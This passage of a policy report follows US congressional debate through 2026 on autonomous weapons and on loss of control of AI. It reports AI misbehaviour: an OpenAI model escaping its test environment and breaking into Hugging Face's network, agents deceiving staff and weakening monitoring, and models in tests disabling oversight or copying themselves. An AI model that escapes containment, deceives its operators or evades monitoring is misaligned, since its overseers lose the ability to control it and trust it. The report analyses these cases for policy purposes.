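| Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam | "Ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Large parts went into the Senate committee's bill |
| Kelly and Tom Cotton | A study of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills | Went into the Senate committee's bill |
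| Kirsten Gillibrand | A ban on AI in nuclear targeting | The Senate committee left the ban out |
| Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, separately | More specific protection against domestic surveillance | The Senate committee chose weaker wording |
| House Armed Services Committee | An order to the Pentagon to update its own policy | Stayed in the bill the committee sent to the House |

Reed was the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons held the same position on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill. They introduced their bill on June 8, two days before the Armed Services Committee finished its markup. Reed's rank gave the proposal a place in the defense bill that the other sponsors could not count on. Kelly also sat on the committee, and *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and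 Oyer, 2026) describes the provision on lethal force as his addition.

The Senate text would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make it more precise. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, turning the 2024 policy into a prohibition. The Senate Armed Services Committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its summary says the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill largely allows autonomous weapons and regulates how the military tests and supervises them.

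Its main safeguard could be weaker in practice than it appears. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It is also unclear from the text whether officials could still waive the reviews.

The House text would require much less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, while the president's memorandum allowed 90 days, so the Pentagon could have rewritten the directive before the House deadline. The update would still have to preserve human command responsibility and identify who authorizes, supervises and can end each use of force.

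On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 on beginning debate on its version of the defense bill, and the motion failed because Democrats objected to the bill's size and to Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk. This also held up the autonomy rules that senior Democrats had written. The House passed its version 216 to 212, with 205 Democrats against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. In mid-October, the Senate's version was still the one its committee had approved, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

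The compromise text and the votes that follow will determine whether any of the limits become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates that text to December 8. None of the proposals in the table had become law by then. Within months, the dispute with Anthropic had moved limits on autonomous weapons into a committee-approved bill, much further than a decade of campaigning had moved them.

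### Should Congress write the limits into law?

The deterrence argument is that an enemy will attack if it expects to win, and that some defenses only work at machine speed. A ship that faces dozens of drones at once can't wait for an officer to approve each shot. If China fields weapons that decide faster, an American commander bound by a stricter law could lose the first battle, or fail to deter it. This is a strong argument against a ban or a requirement to approve every target. It is weaker against the Senate text, which would let a ship's crew switch on its defenses and supervise them.

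Opponents of a statute also worry about rigidity. The Pentagon can revise a directive in months, but Congress might need years to correct a bad definition. Definitions are already a problem. Senate bill S. 4656 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets on its own, while S. 4697 defines it as one that can identify, select or engage them. Because of the "or", the second definition could cover a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves the shooting to a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not replacement. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that links sensors to weapons, which a law written around individual drones would miss.

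Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put all or part of the directive into law, include a waiver, and have the law expire after a year or two so that members have to reconsider it. This would meet much of the objection, although a law with an easy waiver might not restrain a secretary who wanted to ignore it.

Opponents also say that a special statute is unnecessary because the law of war, which applies to any weapon, already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. But that law mostly governs how people use force, and has few rules on how much testing a weapon's software needs or what records the weapon must keep. The Senate's requirement to log how a weapon selected its targets would make the law of war easier to enforce, since investigators could find out why the weapon struck a particular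 building.

For supporters, the strongest reason to legislate is that one administration can undo another's safeguards. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued in October 2026 that the NDAA should include robust guardrails to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. A statute would also settle in public the issues Anthropic and Hegseth fought over in a contract. People who object to a company deciding how the military fights have a reason to want Congress to decide, as do people who object to a defense secretary deciding alone. Europe offers no model because the EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

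The Pentagon is not waiting for legislation to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced plans for the command on September 30, 2026, and a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A full combatant command needs authorization from Congress, and the memo schedules talks on new powers by the end of December. If no legislation comes, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

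## Why did loss of control get so little attention in Congress before September 2026?

Expert witnesses explained loss of control to senators in July 2023. The first prominent bill to define it came more than two years later, and by the end of August 2026 no committee had voted on a bill mainly about it. Members who wanted to act on catastrophic AI risks usually focused on dangers that security agencies already handled, such as biological weapons and hacking.

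| Date | Step | Place of loss of control | Furthest point by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Mentioned | Hearing |
| July 2023 | Second hearing by the same subcommittee | A main topic of testimony | Hearing |
| 2024 | ENFORCE Act on export controls | One of several threats | House committee approval |
| 2024 | Romney framework, later a bill | Left out | Referred to a Senate committee |
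| September 2024 | Senate hearing with AI company insiders | Mentioned | Hearing |
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act | Main subject | Referred to a Senate committee |
| April 2026 | House Oversight roundtable | Mentioned | Discussion only |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | One of several subjects | Draft, never introduced |
| July 2026 | Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Main subject | Introduced |
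| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | One of several subjects | Referred to two House committees |

### Testimony without a bill

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by talking about personal data, disinformation and inequality, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Later he quoted an old statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

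The July hearing went much further. Its three witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In written testimony, Russell described a decade of research on "the problem of control", meaning how people can keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than themselves (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the hearing focused on existential risk "a surprising amount".

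Senators did not necessarily take the same message from it. The next day's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023), highlighted Hawley's questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and jobs moving overseas, all subjects on which he already had a record. The licensing plan Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that September could have covered loss of control, but it never became a bill that a committee voted on.

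Witnesses kept raising loss of control. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists four people with inside experience of AI companies who testified before the same subcommittee in September 2024. One was Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told senators that many people at the leading companies thought success could at worst lead to human extinction. The topics of hearings shifted after the majority changed. In spring 2025 an analyst from the R Street Institute testified at three House hearings on AI, which covered the Chinese company DeepSeek, European and state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. Loss of control still came up in passing, as when Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked at a hearing on China that June about any country, including the United States, losing control of its systems.

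### The framework that left it out

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published what they called the first congressional framework devoted to extreme AI risks. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney said the aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Jack Reed).

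The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, pointed out the gap within weeks. In *Romney Framework comments* (MIRI, 2024), it called the framework an excellent first step but asked the senators to add the risk that a system would misbehave without anyone misusing it. It mainly recommended testing models for dangerous autonomy, such as copying themselves out of a company's computers or deceiving their operators. Developers would have to run these tests during training as well as before release, because a model could cause harm before any customer used it.

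The senators did not take the advice. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have created a Commerce Department office that could forbid the release of a model. But it barred the office from requiring tests for anything but chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The office could study "unforeseen challenges", which might have let it write about loss of control but not regulate it. Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, two weeks before the Congress ended, so it had no chance of a vote.

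### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train to submit them to a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

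The bill lists seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario, and a system has to meet only one to qualify. They range from alarming behavior, such as subverting attempts to shut the system down, to any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French. This breadth matters less than it would in a criminal law, because the program would only collect data on how likely such behavior is. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and its options for superintelligence could include nationalization.

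The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. That referral was still its latest recorded action in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

### The spring and summer of 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Members asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, the war with Iran and energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, acknowledged that AI was not going away, then asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) mentions no plan for a bill.

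On June 4 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and pay licensed outside auditors to check them every six months. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) compares the draft with state laws and finds that the draft's definition of an incident omitted models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the attention to loss of control but opposed the draft's three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (from the law firm ArentFox Schiff) noted that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

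In July one of OpenAI's models escaped its testing environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. Two days later House members introduced two bills that named loss of control.

The first was the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million to develop. They would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems and to report dangerous incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine the company up to $20 million a day if it refused. The company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime.

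The draft of this bill is timestamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident did not inspire the kill switch, although Lieu and Moran used it to argue for one. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal has to be ready when a problem gets attention. But the bill may not cover the incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's model escaped during a test. Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the incident. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped being structured once the model was inside another company's network, but the text leaves this unclear.

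Obernolte and Trahan introduced the other bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), based on their June draft. It counts loss of control as an incident developers must report and restores deception to the list. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), already included both. The bill treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

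Even after the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, thought the bill took containment for granted. He wanted explicit containment rules and a markup in September, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of September 9, the bill had not moved since its referral on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

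### What held it back

Before July 2026, there was no well-known victim of an AI system that had escaped its developers, so nobody could testify about that harm as parents had about chatbots. Hugging Face then became a victim of sorts, and its policy manager called for standard disclosure rules. But a company with a breached network attracts less sympathy than a bereaved mother, and its losses fell far short of the catastrophe the bills were meant to prevent.

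Legislators also could not learn how likely the catastrophe was, because experts disagree. Researchers who warn of extreme risks concede that there is no consensus on how those risks would arise or how to manage them. The probability affects whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a rule would cut its probability by a tenth. If that probability is 5 percent, the rule is worth $50 billion. If it is one in 100,000, the rule is worth $10 million. A rule that cost companies $1 billion would be worth adopting only in the first case.

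Few congressional offices can judge such a dispute for themselves. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff often come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI" (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*). Company briefings fill part of the gap. Hawley and Blumenthal's answer was mandatory testing, which would give Congress data before it chose a rule but would also burden the companies.

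Congress hopes those companies will beat China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She was objecting to 50 different state laws, but opponents can use the same argument against a federal law. A kill switch is especially open to this argument because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and the secretary of homeland security could not shut down copies running on other people's computers. Supporters reply that being able to control AI systems helps companies sell them. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backed the bill.

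The committee structure is the easiest obstacle to document, because the senators who learned most about loss of control did not control the bills about it. A Judiciary subcommittee heard most of the testimony, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Commerce Committee, where neither of them sat. Its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted fewer restraints on the industry. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science. Obernolte and Trahan both sat on a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce but held no leadership post there, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The kill switch bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, which suggests that yet another committee would handle it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Hawley planned an investigation by a Homeland Security subcommittee.

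Members may also have feared sounding extreme. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), Blumenthal began the July 2023 hearing by insisting that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy", which suggests he expected some people to think it was. Three years later, Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw, began an article on the kill switch bill with the *Terminator* films. Crane's careful preface at the roundtable also fits this explanation. But no public evidence shows that a member dropped the subject for fear of ridicule, and voters may be less skeptical than members assume. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, that found 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Supporting an idea in a poll requires no tradeoffs, so the result shows that voters find the requirement acceptable, but not that they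 consider it urgent.

### Why misuse got further

Misuse means a person using AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power company. Congress already had laws, agencies and committees for both dangers. Romney's bill cited warnings from the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence community and officials at the Energy Department. It required the new office to work with eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. No agency had a comparable history with loss of control.

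Misuse is also easier to test for than loss of control. MIRI explained that evaluators can ask experts to name the most dangerous actions and see whether a model helps with them. Romney's bill would have measured the result against what a person could do without the model. To test whether a model might act dangerously on its own, evaluators would need to know everything it can do, and nobody has a reliable way to find out.

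Misuse of AI involves a terrorist or a foreign government, and members of both parties can oppose terrorists without blaming anyone who might object. Loss of control would likely be the fault of an American company that made a mistake.

The advantage is clearest in modest measures, such as the security provisions in the annual defense bills. The bill on the government's AI testing center, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, fits this pattern. It would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported. The Biden administration had called it the AI Safety Institute. The executive branch went further that month, using export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models because of their hacking ability. *The path for federal frontier AI governance* (Americans for Responsible Innovation) calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

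Bills that mentioned loss of control got furthest when they treated it as a security matter. The ENFORCE Act, an export bill that a House committee approved in 2024, listed it alongside AI's potential to help people make weapons.

But a focus on misuse did not get strict rules passed. Romney's bill and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would both have made the release of a model depend on a company's cooperation with a federal office, stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee. Romney's bill came too late in the session to be a fair test, although the senators behind it had published their framework eight months earlier. The difference between misuse and loss of control may therefore explain which risk got hearings, studies and testing centers better than it explains why neither got binding rules.

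### The case for leaving it alone

Some skeptics think the risk is remote. Until the summer of 2026, they could point out that the evidence came mostly from controlled tests, in which models had tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers. Companies also have good reason to keep control of products worth billions of dollars. The OpenAI incident weakened the argument about controlled tests, because a model got out and attacked a real company. It did not show that people would be unable to stop such a system, which the catastrophic warnings depend on. Atkinson's position is moderate, since he told the roundtable that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety.

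Skeptics can also argue that early rules will be wrong. The bills of 2024 and 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. MIRI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. On that estimate, developers could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover it. MIRI concluded that regulators need the power to lower the threshold quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

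Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case against the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without consent and power concentrated in a few companies. Mitchell was later one of the four witnesses at the insiders' hearing. Legislators may also ask companies fewer questions about the products they sell now if those companies can present themselves as guardians against a future superintelligence.

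### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

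This is good evidence about the public, at least in the short term, but weaker evidence about Congress. People can worry about two things at once, but time a committee spends on one subject is not available for others.

Congress's record also gives little support to the distraction argument. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their risk evaluation bill 13 days after they heard from parents whose children had died, and their bill on companion chatbots about a month later. The chatbot bill has gone much further. A Senate committee advanced child-safety proposals in August 2026 while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, and Steptoe's tracker that month listed about three times as many bills on chatbots as on catastrophic risks. If either subject was crowding out the other, present harms seem to have been crowding out catastrophic risks.

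One issue is most likely to crowd out another on the House or Senate floor, where time is scarcest. No bill mainly about loss of control had reached the floor by the end of August 2026, so the distraction argument had not yet been tested there.

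## What did the warnings of September 2026 change in Congress?

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Before the election on November 3, the Senate held a hearing on rogue AI, and progressives proposed a ban on superintelligence. But neither chamber passed a bill on loss of control, and the committee working on the one most likely to pass did not vote on it.

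Birkland's theory concerns events that do visible damage, such as oil spills and earthquakes. In September a warning got a response before any catastrophe had happened, although it came after a summer of smaller incidents.

### From the incidents to the resignation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, other companies reported that their models had also entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed its fourth case the day after Coxon resigned. According to Lau and colleagues, public concern was mostly about cybersecurity in August and shifted toward loss of human control only in September.

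Coxon had worked at OpenAI before spending four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his equity when he left. Current Anthropic employees then publicly backed him. One, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and another, Samuel Marks, said it could happen within a few years. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day.

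Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and the reaction included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Most were Democrats. Among the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI, and Ted Cruz talked on the television program *The View* about regulating "catastrophic risks". ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries said Congress should "act urgently". Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

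### Four days left in the House

The House had only four working days before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for the data center bill and scheduled nothing on AI safety. He told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race with China, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Two days later, he said AI companies "can self-police". President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

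Senate Republican leaders were less dismissive but did not hurry. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15. John Barrasso, the majority whip, doubted that any proposal would be ready for a vote. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules.

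The most likely bill was one that Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar. Work on it predated the warnings, as Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". By mid-September the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three days after Coxon's resignation, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators were already arguing over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

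On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled. Cruz was "frustrated" that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Some senators tried to bypass the committees by asking for unanimous consent. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to do this for a kill switch that companies would control themselves, because he thought a broader bill would be "impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Republican senators blocked two attempts to fast-track AI safety bills in September. An objection stopped Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep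 pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can block such a request, so these failures do not show how many senators opposed the bills.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the most ambitious response on September 23. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

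The ban also covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Deception may be the broadest of these. A week later, the head of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, told senators that researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people. If he was right, the ban could apply to existing systems, depending on how the new department interpreted it.

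Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems if their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar noted that other industries do not get to regulate themselves based on how much risk they are willing to tolerate. Critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had campaigned for rules on loss of control, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

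A new department would also take time to create. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took 14 months to pass the law that established the Department of Homeland Security, even though nearly everyone agreed that the threat was real. The ban did widen the range of proposals under discussion, so rules on testing and reporting may have looked more moderate beside it.

### Briefings and a hearing

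Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing planned for September 16 with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In the House, Science Committee chair Brian Babin announced an inquiry on September 10 into foreign influence on US policy on AI and energy. By September 15, when he issued a statement about the AI agents' attack, the committee had been briefed on it. As of late November, the committee's Republicans list no newer statement on AI.

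A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held the public hearing on September 30. The subcommittee's formal subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley's testing bill was in the Commerce Committee, but he could use the subcommittee to raise the problem without Cruz's consent. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

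Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke directly about loss of control. He described a future in which AI systems would do nearly all the research at AI companies, and people would resemble a board of directors that relies on its employees to explain what is happening. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

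The senators disagreed more about China than about the danger. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. His point weakens the assumption that China would accept any risk to win, but China might still not slow development of systems it believed it could control.

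### The White House accord

The day before the hearing, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a weak auditor would not be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but that would be an indirect way to enforce a safety rule. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The assessment should arrive around the end of January, a few weeks into the new Congress.

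Kingdon observed that a policy window can close because people feel they have dealt with a problem. The accord gave Republican leaders a reason to feel that way, but it did not cause the Senate talks to stall, since Cruz and Klobuchar had described the standstill before Trump and the executives signed it. The accord could help a later bill. The FRONTIER Act already included outside audits, and companies that have hired auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring audits is unworkable.

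### Attention compared with action

| Measure | Before September 8 | September 8 to November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Members calling for action | A smaller group, by Reuters' account | Dozens, mostly Democrats |
| Hearing titles that refer to rogue AI or loss of control | None from March 2025 to May 2026 | One |
| New bills that address loss of control | At least three, counting from September 2025 | At least two |
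| Committee votes on a bill mainly about it | None | None reported |
| Laws | None | None |

Public statements increased much more than committee or floor activity. Statements require little of members, while cosponsoring a bill commits them to a particular remedy, and Roll Call found on September 15 that no safety bill had a critical mass of support. Congress records the date each cosponsor signs, so researchers could count how many of the members who spoke up that week later signed the FRONTIER Act or the kill switch bill.

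Two representatives also founded an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, whose aims include working on a federal framework. A caucus cannot receive bills or hold a markup, so its founding belongs with the statements.

The content of proposals changed too. Mitt Romney and other senators had declined to cover loss of control in their 2024 bill on extreme AI risks. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let a court be asked to block a model because it might escape its developer's control, as well as for risks from bioweapons and cyberattacks. The threshold was high, since the risk had to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds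 and change the language on overriding state laws.

### Is a warning a focusing event?

The table applies Birkland's five conditions for a focusing event to the Hugging Face attack and to Coxon's resignation.

| Condition | Attack on Hugging Face | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Rare | Yes in July, less so as companies disclosed more cases | Insiders had resigned and warned before |
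| Harmful, or shows worse harm is possible | Yes, though the damage was limited | No harm, only a prediction of it |
| Harm falls on a particular community | One company and its users | Potentially everyone |
| Public and policymakers learn together | Yes, after the company | Yes |

The attack comes close to meeting the definition, but the resignation does not, because a warning is a person's judgment about the future and skeptics can reject it without disputing any fact. For example, Johnson could say the concerns were overstated, which he could not have said about an oil spill.

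Yet the resignation drew more members into the debate than the attack had. One explanation is that the effects of the two events combined. In September 2024 Helen Toner had told a Senate subcommittee much the same thing as Coxon wrote, and no comparable wave of calls followed. By 2026 Coxon's readers knew of real incidents, and the heads of leading companies soon agreed that development should slow. The attack had prompted House bills within two days, but their sponsors had already drafted them, and the August recess followed.

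Members who explained themselves tended to cite the incidents. When Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their testing bill, they wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is weak evidence about what changed other members' minds, since both senators had backed the bill for a year. It does suggest they thought an attack would persuade colleagues more than a resignation would. The warning's main contribution may have been to recast a string of security failures as evidence about whether people could stay in charge of AI.

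On September 17 OpenAI announced six further cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. This behavior is closer to loss of control than a break-in during a security test is. October is a poor test of whether incidents alone drive surges in congressional attention, because the House was in recess and members were campaigning.

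Outside Congress, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council on October 5, where representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). A city council has little power over how companies train AI models, but it could hold a hearing without waiting for an election.

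A disaster with victims can move Congress to act even when its calendar is crowded. In June 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Lawmakers had proposals ready both then and in September 2026. But in 2022 the leaders of both Senate parties wanted a deal. In 2026 the speaker and the president publicly opposed new AI rules within a week of the resignation, and without a disaster, their opposition was enough to keep a bill off the floor.

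### What the election added

On November 3 Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress (Hendrix 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). The question combined the two subjects, so it did not distinguish voters angry about a data center from voters afraid of superintelligence.

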